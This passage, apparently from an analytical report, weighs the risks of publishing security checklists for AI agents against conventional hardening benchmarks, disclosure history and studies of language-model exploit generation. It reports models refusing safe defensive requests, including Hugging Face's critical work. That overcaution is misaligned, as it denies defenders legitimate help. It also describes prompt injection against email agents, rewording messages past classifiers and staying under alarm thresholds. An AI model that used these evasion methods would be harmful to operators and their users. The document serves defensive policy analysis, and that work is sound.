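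Even a control in the "publish" column fails if the operator sets it up badly. A detailed entry should therefore include the common mistakes, such as approving a whole email service or asking for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. Attackers may look for operators who have made these mistakes, though an operator can correct them by changing a setting. But operators have to wait for the developer to fix a weakness in a trained model. If someone publishes a working attack in the meantime, the operator can do little except take tools away from the agent.

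## How conventional security benchmarks compare

Administrators have used public checklists to secure ordinary computers for more than twenty years. Many of these hardening benchmarks are free to download, and they usually give exact settings and step-by-step checks, whereas most lists for AI agents leave testing to the reader. Supporters of full publication can reasonably ask why agents should be different, and the answer depends on what an attacker can do with a published entry.

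### Who writes the lists

Software often ships with its stricter security settings turned off so that it works for as many customers as possible. According to Quinn and Heiserman, choosing better settings is slow and difficult even for experienced administrators. It therefore makes sense for a few experts to do the work once and share the result.

NIST's National Checklist Program, described in Quinn and Heiserman's guidelines of May 2026, is a public catalogue of security checklists written by software suppliers, government agencies and other organisations. Whoever develops a checklist tests it on the product and submits it with its documentation. NIST checks that the package is complete, posts the draft for 30 days of public comment, and then gives the developer another 30 days to respond. NIST does not usually examine the quality of the advice in depth or guarantee that a checklist is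 accurate, so the quality of the review depends largely on who reads the draft.

Quinn and Heiserman sort security checklists by where people will use them. Checklists for stand-alone computers should be simple enough for a novice to apply. Much stricter checklists are meant for machines that attackers are likely to target or that hold confidential data, such as medical records. A novice who applies one of these could damage a system beyond repair. A dental practice, for example, may need a strict checklist for its patient records but have nobody who could apply it safely.

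According to the guidelines, which cite a procurement rule, federal agencies must also use checklists from the catalogue when suitable ones exist. NIST qualified this on 8 June 2026 in a note on its web page for Quinn and Heiserman. The procurement rules now in use omit the cited clause, and the final version is still under review.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit founded in 2000, publishes more than 100 Benchmarks for operating systems, cloud services, phones and other products. More than 12,000 professionals belong to the communities that develop them. Experts write a draft, volunteers test it and comment, and the experts revise it until they have dealt with all the feedback. A final review lasts two weeks. Anyone who disagrees with a published setting can open a ticket, and CIS may change it in the next release. Most Benchmarks have a Level 1 profile, designed to protect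 a computer without hindering ordinary work, and a stricter Level 2 profile, which can disrupt an organisation that applies it carelessly.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs) for products that the US military uses. Under DISA's *Vendor STIG Process Guide* (2025), a supplier can ask to write the guide for its own product. DISA gives the supplier a template of requirements for that type of technology, and the supplier explains how the product meets each one. A specialist then follows the draft instructions on a working copy of the product to check that the instructions find and correct faults. This test is more demanding than NIST's screening because someone other than the author has to make the instructions work.

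### What an entry contains

CIS explains its format with an entry from the Windows 11 Benchmark, which recommends a minimum password length.

| Part of the entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Description | The setting controls the shortest password a user can choose. The recommended value is 14 or more characters. |
| Rationale | Attackers guess common words and phrases, or try every possible combination. |
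| Impact | Users may keep very long passwords somewhere insecure, and those who mistype them may lock themselves out. |
| Audit | Open the setting at the stated menu path and confirm its value. |
| Remediation | Use the same menu path to set the value to 14 or more. |

DISA's entries have similar parts, called the requirement, the discussion, the check and the fix. Each entry also has one of three severity ratings. The highest is for weaknesses that would directly and immediately compromise a system if someone exploited them.

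The rules for writing these entries require "must" instead of "should". Each check has to give exact steps that don't change any settings, and specify which result counts as a fault, or "finding". Repeating a fix must produce the same settings every time. In one of DISA's examples, the assessor runs a command that looks for Bluetooth components, and any result is a finding. A note at the top exempts systems where people need Bluetooth for approved devices. Two assessors who follow such an entry should reach the same answer, which is unlikely if they have only the five-country advice to make input validation "robust".

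Exact entries also allow software to do the checking. Some CIS Benchmarks are more than 1,000 pages long and contain hundreds of recommendations, which would be tedious to check by hand. CIS supplies a scanner that compares a computer with the list and reports the differences. Quinn and Heiserman encourage organisations to run such scans continuously so that they detect unauthorised changes quickly.

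Automation can also repeat mistakes. NIST has a tool that checks the format of machine-readable checklists but not their logic. It would accept a rule that tests whether the minimum password length equals 14 when the author meant at least 14, and every scanner using that rule would report a stricter setting as a fault.

CIS reserves the full scanner and the Word, Excel and machine-readable versions of its Benchmarks for paying members. This restriction does little to keep information from attackers, because the free PDFs contain the same recommendations.

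For many settings, knowing the required value would not help an attacker much. Suppose an attacker knows that an organisation requires passwords of at least 14 characters, and plans to try every possible password. The attacker can skip all the shorter ones. If users choose random strings from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, each extra character multiplies the number of possible passwords by 95. The shorter passwords therefore make up only about 1/95 of those with 14 characters or fewer, so knowing the rule saves the attacker about 1% of the work.

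People do not choose passwords at random, and many will stop at exactly 14 characters, so publishing a 14-character minimum also gives attackers a hint about where to look first. The organisation can still publish the rule because its protection comes from each user's password, which is secret and easy to replace, like the key in Kerckhoffs's cipher.

### What the programmes publish and withhold

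Quinn and Heiserman discuss the attacks that checklists can prevent, but not whether attackers might read the checklists. Under its procedures, NIST does not expect developers to send it confidential information, and it treats reviewers' emails as public records. A reviewer who told NIST that a draft left a product exposed would therefore put that weakness on the public record.

Developers also complete a public form with a field for known issues. The field covers functions that might stop working after someone applies the checklist, so a developer can fill it in without mentioning any attack that the settings fail to stop. CIS does not mention misuse in its introduction to the Benchmarks or its answers to common questions. None of this shows that the programmes considered the danger and dismissed it.

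DISA does withhold some information. The supplier has to give each requirement in the template one of four statuses:

- The product can meet the requirement if someone configures it correctly.
- The product always meets the requirement, and nobody can change that.
- The product does not meet the requirement, and there is no technical way to make it do so.
- The requirement does not apply to the product.

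DISA publishes only the requirements that need configuration. On request, it gives the rest, along with a compliance report on the product, to the officials who decide whether a military system's risks are acceptable. It classes this material as Controlled Unclassified Information, a US government category for unclassified information that still needs protection.

The public part of a STIG therefore includes the risk, the control, the exact rule and the verification test, while the product's known gaps stay private. DISA gives the example of a product that can lock an account after several failed logins but cannot count only the failures within a set period. The supplier must explain what is missing, suggest how to reduce the risk and describe the risk that remains. This resembles the tiered release that critics of full publication want, except that DISA publishes the tests and exact rules,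 which many of those critics would restrict.

An attacker could still work out which requirements are missing from a product's guide by comparing it with DISA's general requirements. DISA publishes many of these, and each entry in the guide keeps the identifier of the general requirement behind it. But DISA withholds requirements that the product fails, always meets or does not need, so the attacker would not know which reason explains an omission, though an attacker with a copy of the product could test it.

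The only specific reason DISA gives for withholding a product's security gaps is to protect the supplier's proprietary information, so its practice doesn't clearly support keeping gaps from attackers. A supplier might want the same secrecy simply to avoid embarrassment. A hospital that buys the product can't see which of the military's requirements the product fails, and DISA's process sets no date for publishing those failures. The secrecy does less harm to military users than to everyone else, because the officials who accept the risk can see the gaps.

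DISA may also restrict some guides entirely. Johnson's *DISA unveils Cyber.mil as new home of cybersecurity standards* describes a guide portal open only to people with a Defense Department access card. DISA also has a public site. Its *FAQ Topics* explains how to open the guides and mentions two style sheets, labelled "unclass" and "fouo" (usually short for "for official use only"). The second label suggests that some guides were not meant for the public, but it does not show how many or why.

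Completed checklists carry the same danger as completed assessments of agents. DISA's *STIG Viewer 3.x User Guide* (2026) describes software that assessors use to record details of the machine they are checking and their findings for each rule. Quinn and Heiserman want organisations to document every departure from a checklist, with its reason and effect. An organisation can keep these records private, along with its system security plan, which describes how it protects a particular system.

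### Whether hardening reduces successful attacks

Quinn and Heiserman write that well-written checklists can markedly reduce the number of ways to attack a product. This is plausible, since nobody can break into a computer through a service that is not running. But they cite no measurements of successful attacks. All eight of their references are laws, regulations or other NIST publications.

CIS's Community Defense Model estimates the benefit of recommended measures by counting how many known attack techniques they should stop. Such a count can show that the advice addresses the methods attackers use, but not how many attacks fail in practice, because organisations install controls imperfectly and attackers can switch techniques.

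Records of real attacks provide a more direct test. An insurer can compare claims from customers who harden their computers with claims from those who don't. Evaluators of a certification scheme, such as the UK's Cyber Essentials, can compare certified organisations with uncertified ones. Self-selection can bias both comparisons. Organisations that choose to harden their systems may also install updates sooner, train their staff better and spend more on security, so they might suffer fewer attacks even if hardening did nothing.

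An invented example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose 2% of 500 careful firms and 6% of 500 careless firms suffer a successful attack each year. Hardening doesn't change either rate, but 80% of the careful firms do it, compared with 20% of the careless ones.

| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 400 | 100 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 2.8% |
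| Not hardened | 100 | 400 | 2 + 24 = 26 | 5.2% |

The hardened firms suffer 46% fewer successful attacks, although hardening prevented no attacks. An insurer could avoid crediting hardening for the difference by comparing careful firms only with other careful firms, but it would need a reliable way to tell how careful each one was. A questionnaire is a poor way to find out, since firms that want cheaper insurance have a reason to overstate how careful they are.

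Introducing new settings in stages allows a fairer comparison. Quinn and Heiserman advise large organisations to try new settings on pilot groups before applying them everywhere. If an organisation chose those groups at random, it could compare them with computers still waiting for the change. A single organisation would probably see too few successful attacks to learn much, so several would have to pool their results. They would also have to compare whole offices or networks if an attack on one computer could spread to others.

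Even a sound study would measure the benefit of applying a list, not of publishing it. A firm that received the same instructions privately would gain the same protection. The argument for publishing depends on how many more organisations apply the list because it is public. Quinn and Heiserman mention that checklists allow smaller organisations to adopt recommended settings, but don't estimate how many do.

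Studies of conventional hardening have an advantage over most laboratory tests of agent controls because the checklists have been public for years, and any attacker could have read them before attacking. Attackers' success rate against hardened computers therefore includes attacks by people who knew what to expect. It is closer to *k*, the rate for informed attackers in the earlier calculation, than to *q*, the rate for uninformed ones.

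### A login setting and a text classifier

Many Linux servers run a program called SSH, which lets people log in over a network. A common hardening rule is to stop the main administrator account, root, from logging in this way. Attackers already know the account's name, so they would need only its password to take control of the server. To apply the rule, an administrator changes a line in a configuration file and restarts the program. An auditor can check the setting the program is using.

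An attacker who reads the rule against remote root login over SSH can guess that a well-run server follows it. But the server refuses such a login even if the password is correct, so guessing the password does not help. The attacker does save time, and avoids the risk of setting off an alarm, by skipping root and trying an employee's account. The rule does not protect that account, and it may not help if SSH itself has a flaw, but a good benchmark has other entries for those dangers.

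An attacker gains more from knowing that a classifier screens an email agent's messages than from knowing that a server refuses root logins. The attacker can keep rewording a message until one version gets past the classifier, and a copy of the classifier may show how each change affects the score. Rewording a request for a root login doesn't help, because the server checks only the account.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. An attacker who keeps trying will get past a control that rarely fails more and more times, as in the Gray Swan competition, while the server's rule still blocks every remote root login.

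Some conventional settings also contain limits that an attacker can stay below. Suppose a published rule locks an account for a while after three failed logins in 15 minutes. An attacker who knows the rule can make two guesses every 15 minutes without triggering the lock. That allows only 192 guesses a day on each account, which is far too few to guess a good password, so the limit still works when everyone knows it.

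The email agent's alarm at 50 messages an hour is less robust, because a thief who wants one confidential document can send it in a single message. The strength of any exact rule depends on how much harm an attacker can do while complying with it.

### Where the comparison holds

The contrast is clearest between ordinary settings and probabilistic agent controls.

| | Conventional setting | Probabilistic agent control |
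|---|---|---|
| Result of a check | Pass or fail | A failure rate, which depends on the attacks tested |
| What the entry covers | A named version of a product | A model that the supplier may change without the operator doing anything |
| How to check it | Scan the setting automatically | Test with attacks, including ones the supplier has not seen |
| What a fix does | Usually closes the weakness that the entry describes | Usually makes attacks less likely to succeed |

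Conventional security checks aren't always clear-cut. A system can pass a check for a 14-character password minimum even if a user chooses "Password123456", which is long enough but easy to guess. A pass shows that the setting has the required value, but an assessor still has to judge whether that value is enough.

Security guides for ordinary software also go out of date as the software changes. DISA warns that it no longer updates its "sunset" guides, so they miss new weaknesses. When a product has no guide, DISA suggests using the one for an earlier version and working out new checks where the old ones no longer work. CIS aims to cover each new Windows version within 90 days. Operators of AI agents may have less warning, because a supplier can replace the model behind an online service overnight. The classifier or the model might become easier to fool even though the settings stay the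 same. A checklist entry for a control that depends on either one should state which model version was tested and include an instruction to repeat the test after every change.

Conventional checklists are a good model for securing much of what surrounds an agent. The email agent has an account with permission to read certain mailboxes, a mail server that may limit its recipients, a network connection, stored passwords and a log of its actions. Each of these has settings that an administrator can change and an auditor can check. Quinn and Heiserman include the hardware and software of AI systems among the products that checklists can cover. Publishers could write exact rules and checks for these parts much as DISA writes its entries. The long use of public benchmarks is a good precedent for publishing them in full.

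DISA's four statuses also help separate the parts of an agent that fit this model from those that don't. A limit on recipients would need to be configured, so DISA's rules would allow the setting, the check and the fix to be published. A requirement that the model never follow instructions in a stranger's email would have a different status, because no setting can guarantee it. The supplier would have to list the classifier as a mitigation and explain the remaining risk. DISA provides wording for a mitigation that supports a security function but doesn't reduce the remaining risk enough.

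Under DISA's current practice, however, the public could not see any of that entry. Agent operators would lose one of the most important warnings on the list, even though attackers already know that prompt injection works. A publisher who borrows DISA's format should therefore state publicly which requirements agents cannot yet meet, and reserve any secrecy for unfixed weaknesses in particular products.

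## What attackers gain from published defensive material

DISA publishes its security tests but keeps a product's failures private. This makes sense as protection against attackers only if the failures would save them more work than the tests do. The table orders defensive material by how much work it leaves an attacker, from most to least.

| Material | Example for the email agent | What the attacker still has to do |
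|---|---|---|
| General advice | Limit where the agent can send mail | Find an operator who has not done so, and devise an attack |
| Audit tool | A program that sends harmless test messages and reports which agents obey them | Devise an attack on the agents that failed |
| Named vulnerability | A notice that one version of a mail product ignores the limit for calendar invitations | Find operators who use that version, and work out how to exploit the fault |
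| Working exploit | A program that uses the fault to take private mail | Find operators who have not fixed it |

Most entries in the agent checklists are general advice, but some are verification tests, which do the same job as audit tools, and some describe known gaps in particular products, which are named vulnerabilities. Most of the research concerns vulnerabilities and exploits, and its results don't carry over to general advice. Attackers learn from a vulnerability notice that every unrepaired copy of a program has a particular fault, but they don't learn of a fault in anyone's system from advice to limit an agent's recipients.

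### The scanner called SATAN

In April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released a free audit tool called SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. Users could scan any computer on the internet and get a report of its weaknesses, with references to the fixes. CERT/CC (1995), the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collected reports of security incidents, listed about a dozen faults that SATAN checked for, all of them already known. It warned that a widely available, easy-to-use tool for finding these faults still increased the threat to sites that had not fixed them.

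According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer World Expects Devil of a Time With Satan Program* (1995), Mike Higgins, who headed the Defense Department's computer security team, was among those who asked Farmer to give SATAN only to a few people who would use it responsibly. Higgins compared Farmer's plan for an open release to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old". Farmer refused to restrict it. He expected attackers to damage many systems with SATAN, and he thought the threat would make administrators rush to repair holes they had ignored. "The holes are there whether or not my program exists," he said. A restricted release might not have worked, because the hacker Kevin Mitnick had already stolen an early copy.

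Donn Parker, a veteran security expert, predicted that the internet would be "completely wrecked" by the program SATAN. People downloaded it more than 10,000 times within a few weeks, according to Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), a retrospective sponsored by a free-speech organisation. A month after the release, Parker conceded that his predictions had not come true but suggested that they still might.

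CERT/CC's *CERT Coordination Center Statistics* do not show a surge in attacks. Reported incidents rose by 75% in 1994, from 1,334 to 2,341, but by only 3% in 1995, to 2,412. CERT/CC attributed the slowdown to newer response teams receiving some of the reports, sites handling more incidents themselves, and its own staff getting better at recognising when several reports belonged to one incident. Its explanation did not mention SATAN. Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, reconstructed 4,299 incidents from CERT/CC's records for 1989 to 1995 and counted slightly fewer in 1995 than in 1994. The records mentioned scanners in 2.6% of these incidents, but they were incomplete and mentioned any tool in only 18%.

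The internet survived, but these counts could easily have missed a smaller increase in harm. In late 1996, Farmer scanned about 2,200 systems for a survey called *Shall We Dust Moscow?*, using SATAN and some further tests. The scans were easy to notice. One user, quoted by SATAN's makers in *Quotes about SATAN*, wrote that the program announced itself "like a rock concert" in the scanned machine's log. Yet Farmer reports in *Testing methodology* that he received only three emails about the survey. If other people's scans attracted as little attention, CERT/CC would have heard about almost none of them.

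The survey also casts some doubt on Farmer's own prediction. *Conclusions and Recommendations* reports potential security problems on 65% of 1,734 hosts that ran websites for banks, newspapers and other prominent organisations, and on 33% of 469 hosts chosen at random. These figures are upper limits, because Farmer didn't break in to confirm the problems. There is also no matching survey from before SATAN's release, so we can't tell how many administrators it had prompted to make repairs. But 20 months after the release, many operators had apparently not rushed to fix their systems.

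SATAN's history therefore gives little support to either side's confidence. It shows how an audit tool can help an attacker without disclosing new flaws, by finding systems that still have old ones. CERT/CC pointed out that administrators who scanned their own systems would see the same information as an attacker.

### Octo Tempest's use of audit tools

Criminals have since used defenders' tools in documented attacks. *Octo Tempest Crosses Boundaries to Facilitate Extortion, Encryption, and Destruction* (Microsoft, 2023) describes a group that often gets into companies by deceiving their help desks. Once inside, the group used PingCastle and ADRecon to study the victim's Active Directory, the Microsoft software that many organisations use to manage accounts and permissions. Administrators use PingCastle to find weak settings in Active Directory so they can correct them.

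Microsoft's account shows that the group used the tools, but not how much time they saved or whether any attack would have failed without them. The attackers also downloaded lists of users, groups and devices from victims' cloud accounts, so they had other ways to get some of the same information.

An intruder who runs an audit tool inside a company can turn general knowledge about weak settings into something close to a completed assessment of that company. A public test suite for AI agents could do the same for someone who had stolen an employee's login. The test suite would be more dangerous than the list of recommended controls behind it, because it would show that person which controls were missing. Operators can watch for unexpected tests of their agents, much as CERT/CC advised administrators to watch for heavy scanning.

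### Attacks before and after disclosure

Named vulnerabilities are easier to study because each has a publication date. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase With Vulnerability Disclosure?*, compared attacks on secret flaws, public flaws without a patch, and public flaws with one. On average, flaws with a patch attracted the most attacks. When a patch was the first public sign of a flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. One likely reason is that attackers can compare the program before and after the patch to find the flaw, so even a fix published without a description of the flaw can reveal it.

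If the flaw was already public, releasing a fix reduced the number of attacks at first, but the number increased again over time. The effect of publishing a fix depended on what attackers already knew.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before public disclosure, using records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. Nobody had previously known that 11 of these were exploited so early. The early attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the vulnerability.

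Both sides of the argument over publication can use these figures. For about ten months, secrecy left defenders unaware of the flaws while a few attackers exploited them. It also kept the flaws from a much larger number of attackers, who started using them as soon as the secrecy ended. The figures count attacks whether or not they succeeded, and many of the later ones will have failed because the target had installed a patch or updated its security software. The sample is also small and includes only flaws that some attackers had already found.

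Attacks on email agents could multiply if a publisher disclosed that a widely used agent did not apply its recipient limit to calendar invitations, because thousands of operators might have the same fault. There is little reason to expect a similar increase when OWASP adds a risk to its list.

### Rescorla's doubt about finding flaws

Before Arora and colleagues studied what happens after disclosure, Eric Rescorla had asked in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004) whether defenders should look for flaws at all. He pointed out that when a defender discloses a flaw, attackers learn of it at once, while many operators install the fix late or never. Finding the flaw prevents harm only if attackers would otherwise have found it themselves. If a program contains a very large number of flaws, two people will rarely find the same one, and fixing one leaves attackers almost as many to find.

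Rescorla found little evidence that programs were running out of flaws as people discovered and repaired them. He concluded that the benefit of finding flaws might be too small to justify the effort and the attacks that follow disclosure.

Later findings were mixed. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security. The rate at which people reported flaws in its original code fell over seven and a half years, which suggests that the number of remaining flaws can shrink. But it shrank slowly, since the median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years.

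Estimates of how often two people find the same flaw vary widely. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of a private collection of secret vulnerabilities, estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of them in a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated 15% to 20% for a larger set of vulnerabilities in browsers and other software. Flaws that someone has chosen to keep secret may be harder to find than those that researchers report, which could explain part of the difference.

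AI models may now be making it more common for different people to find the same flaw independently. In his 2026 draft, Rescorla writes that attackers have AI tools similar to those of defenders, and are likely to find the same flaws and exploit them before operators can install patches. Software maintainers already receive duplicate reports from researchers who use these tools. If Rescorla is right, his 2004 argument has lost one of its main premises, because attackers are now more likely to find a flaw that defenders leave alone.

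That makes secrecy less valuable, but publication still isn't safe, since operators need time to install repairs. The same point also limits the comparison between SATAN and Mythos, the Anthropic model in Pessimists Archive's title. SATAN looked for a short list of faults its makers had given it, while Mythos finds new ones, including 271 in Firefox, according to a Mozilla report that Rescorla cites.

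### Telling attackers about decoys

All of this evidence concerns weaknesses, but the Tularosa study tested what happens when attackers learn about a control. More than 130 professional security testers attacked a practice network. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys (fake systems meant to waste an intruder's time and expose the intrusion) and whether they told the testers that deception might be in use.

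| | Testers not told about deception | Testers told about deception |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | Comparison group | Warning only |
| Decoys present | Decoys only | Decoys and warning |

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) measured how far the testers got. Those who faced decoys and knew about the deception were affected most, compared with testers who faced no decoys and heard nothing about deception. The warning therefore did not ruin the decoys and may have made them more effective, since a tester who suspects that some machines are fake has reason to doubt the real ones too.

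This is direct evidence that announcing a control doesn't always weaken it, but it applies to a particular kind of announcement, in which the testers learned that decoys might exist but not which machines were decoys. Anthropic discloses about as much when it publishes its plan to use fake model weights without identifying them.

Publishers can learn much less from the result about filters, which attackers can practise against. The testers also had an assigned target and no reason to fear arrest. A real criminal who reads about decoys might pick another victim, which would help the operator without necessarily reducing total harm.

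### What descriptions and demonstrations add for AI models

Attackers need skill and time to turn a public description into an attack. AI models reduce how much of each they need, so a description that was fairly harmless ten years ago may be more useful to an attacker now.

In *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 87% of them when it had the public description and 7% when it did not, so most of its success depended on the description. The sample was small and the model is now old, but the experiment isolates the value of a description unusually well.

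In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether two freely downloadable models could build working exploits from source code and descriptions of known vulnerabilities. In half the trials, the models also got a proof of concept, a short demonstration that triggers the flaw. Security experts had graded each demonstration from 1 to 4 by how close it came to a finished attack. The table shows how many vulnerabilities each model exploited at the two highest grades.

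| Grade of the demonstration | Model | Without the demonstration | With the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: a strong, reusable part of an attack | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| 3: a strong, reusable part of an attack | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 4: an attack that needs almost no further work | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| 4: an attack that needs almost no further work | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

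The gain at grade 4 partly follows from how the grade is defined, because those demonstrations were already close to exploits. At grades 3 and 4, both models also used far less computation when they had the demonstration. A grade 1 demonstration shows only that a flaw exists and that an attacker can reach it. On nine of the 12 tasks at that grade, the models produced no working exploits.

The results without a demonstration may matter more for a publisher. With only the source code and a description, the two models together succeeded in 61 of 102 attempts (60%) across both grades, so withholding the demonstration would have stopped only some of these attacks. Because the vulnerabilities were public, the models may have seen some of the exploits in training, and they would probably do worse on new vulnerabilities.

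The demonstrations were difficult to grade. Pairs of experts gave a demonstration the same grade only 52.5% of the time, although they agreed on whether it was above or below grade 2.5 in 82.4% of comparisons. Publishers who apply MLCommons' test of whether information materially reduces the effort of an attack should expect similar disagreements about borderline entries.

Attack agents have more trouble when they start without the target's source code. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source systems that use language models to break into websites and other targets. In tests with a publicly known vulnerability, the systems identified the right flaw but failed to build a working attack in about 57% of runs. Most of these systems used an older DeepSeek model, which may explain some of the difference from Saebo and colleagues' results.

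Peng and colleagues also tested whether reference material helps such systems. They removed the library of security knowledge from six systems that came with one. Three then did markedly better, including one whose score rose from 42 to 57. The library had often supplied information that didn't fit the target, which led the agent to pursue the wrong weakness. Only tested demonstrations for specific known flaws helped consistently.

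These libraries contained material for attackers rather than checklists for defenders. But if general information about attacks often misleads an attacking agent, a general list of recommended controls seems unlikely to help it much. A better model might ignore irrelevant advice, and a person might make better use of the same list.

### Speed, cost and refusals

Turning a public notice into an exploit has become cheap. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that starts from an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, rebuilds the vulnerable program and produces an exploit for it. The system succeeded for 428 of 841 entries (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 each. Defenders can use these exploits to check their repairs, as Granick argued about working code, but an attacker with the same system could produce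 them at the same cost.

Attackers are also acting on disclosures sooner. Mandiant's *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) estimates that the average time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation was 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. VulnCheck's *2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* (2025) counts 159 vulnerabilities first reported as exploited in the first quarter of 2025, and finds that attackers exploited 28.3% of them within a day of disclosure. Both reports count only vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, which are a minority of all vulnerabilities.

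AI probably explains little of the fall in time-to-exploit that Mandiant measured, because skilled people had already become much faster before AI agents could reliably build exploits. The figures still matter for anyone who publishes a known gap in an agent product, because a dental practice that waits a month for its consultant now has little chance of closing the gap before the first attacks.

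Developers can instruct their models to refuse to help attackers, but the models that refuse most often also refuse legitimate requests from defenders. Saebo and colleagues tested seven models whose developers control access and three that anyone can download. Five of the seven refused every risky request, along with 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three downloadable models almost never refused, and they completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks the researchers could check. An attacker who wants to turn a published gap into an exploit can use one of these.

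At least one defender has also had to switch AI models after refusals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Saebo and colleagues report that leading models refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, so the company switched to downloadable ones.

### What an agent checklist adds for an attacker with a model

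Capable models could make a public agent checklist either less or more useful to attackers. An attacker who asks a model how a careful company would protect an email agent will probably get an answer that lists a recipient limit, a filter and an approval step. The more complete such answers are, the less the attacker gains from reading the Australian Signals Directorate's recommendations. A model can recall general practice far more easily than the unfixed gaps in a particular product, so this reduces what attackers gain from general advice much more than what they gain from known gaps.

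A model can also turn each line of advice into tests that an attacker can run. The agencies tell operators to check whether an agent can get past its input filters, but do not explain how. A person might need days to write a varied set of tests from that sentence, while a model could draft one in minutes. In Maiorano's experiment, a language model turned 60 attacks into 300 reworded ones, which shows how easily an attacker who has some material can use a model to produce more. Defenders save the same time, and the dental practice that could never have written its own tests may gain more than a skilled attacker does. If models can write these tests, leaving them out of a checklist no longer keeps them from anyone who can use a model, though official tests that suppliers have not seen would still be useful for measurement.

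No published study appears to have measured how much a checklist for AI agents helps an attacker, whether or not the attacker uses an AI model. The experiments described here suggest a way to measure it. Researchers could give four groups of testers the same AI models and ask them to attack copies of the same email agent. The first group would have only the models, the second would also get the list of risks and controls, the third would get the verification tests as well, and the fourth would get all of this plus the known gaps. The researchers would record how many attacks succeeded, how long they took and how many set off an alarm.

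The group with only the models would be the most important comparison, because it would show how much attackers can already work out for themselves. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment as models improve, and to give groups of defenders the same material so that they could compare the defenders' gains with the attackers'.

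## One public guide examined and its entries rewritten

The security firm SlowMist publishes a free guide to the AI agent OpenClaw. Because the guide covers only this product, it can name exact commands, files and times. It contains all five kinds of information, from bare risks to known gaps. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people control through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, according to *Case Study* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. It can draft emails, arrange meetings and run commands on its owner's computer. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By 26 August 2026, its code had about 388,000 stars, which are public bookmarks, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

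### A guide for the agent to install

SlowMist wrote *openclaw-security-practice-guide* for the OpenClaw agent to read. In the introduction, SlowMist tells owners to give the agent the file in chat, ask it to look for risks or conflicts with the current setup, and then order it to deploy the controls. The agent adds the rules to its own instruction file, tightens file permissions and schedules a nightly audit. Version 2.7 is for OpenClaw 2026.3 and earlier, and version 2.8 Beta is for later releases. Both are written for an agent with full administrator (root) rights on a single-user Linux server.

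In *OpenClaw Security Guide*, huamu668, a user of OpenClaw's add-on directory, reposted the Chinese text of version 2.7. The text divides the controls into three stages.

Before an action, the agent compares the command with two lists. "Red line" commands require it to stop and ask the owner. They fall into seven categories:

- destroying data
- tampering with logins
- sending sensitive data out
- creating lasting access to the computer
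- running disguised code
- obeying installation instructions hidden in documents
- changing the permissions on OpenClaw's core files

"Yellow line" commands include anything the agent runs with administrator rights, changes to the firewall and restarts of known services. The agent may carry them out without asking, but it must log the time, command, reason and result. Before using a new add-on, the agent must read every file in it, search for hidden instructions and wait for the owner's approval.

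During operation, narrow permissions protect two core files, and a stored fingerprint of the main configuration file makes later changes detectable. Before an irreversible step such as a money transfer, the agent must call a separate tool that scores the risk, and stop if the score is too high. The agent may prepare a cryptocurrency payment, but only a person may sign it.

Afterwards, a nightly script checks 13 items, including logins, network connections, changed files and exposed keys. It reports all 13 even when nothing is wrong, so that a missing result isn't mistaken for a pass. It also backs up the agent's files to a private online repository, which SlowMist describes as optional.

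| Kind of information | What SlowMist publishes |
|---|---|
| Risk | Destructive commands, prompt injection, malicious add-ons and fraud |
| Recommended control | The owner's approval, narrow permissions and nightly audits |
| Exact rule or threshold | Named commands and files, the hour of the audit, the size of new file it reports and the risk score that stops a payment |
| Verification test | 19 cases in a companion manual |
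| Known gaps | Four limitations in version 2.7, and more in the introduction's questions and answers |

### Rules that the agent applies to itself

The red and yellow lines are probabilistic controls, because the model decides whether a command crosses one. SlowMist describes the guide as an experiment in giving an AI a "Mental Seal", a set of security beliefs that shapes its later judgement. SlowMist recommends a strong recent model and warns that a weak one may misread the rules and leave the owner worse off than with no policy.

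The choice of model matters a great deal. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw without SlowMist's guide on 47 attack scenarios, using six models. OpenClaw resisted between 17% and 83% of the attacks, depending on the model. Adding a layer that combined pattern rules with human approval changed the range to between 19% and 92%, so the layer did very little for at least one model.

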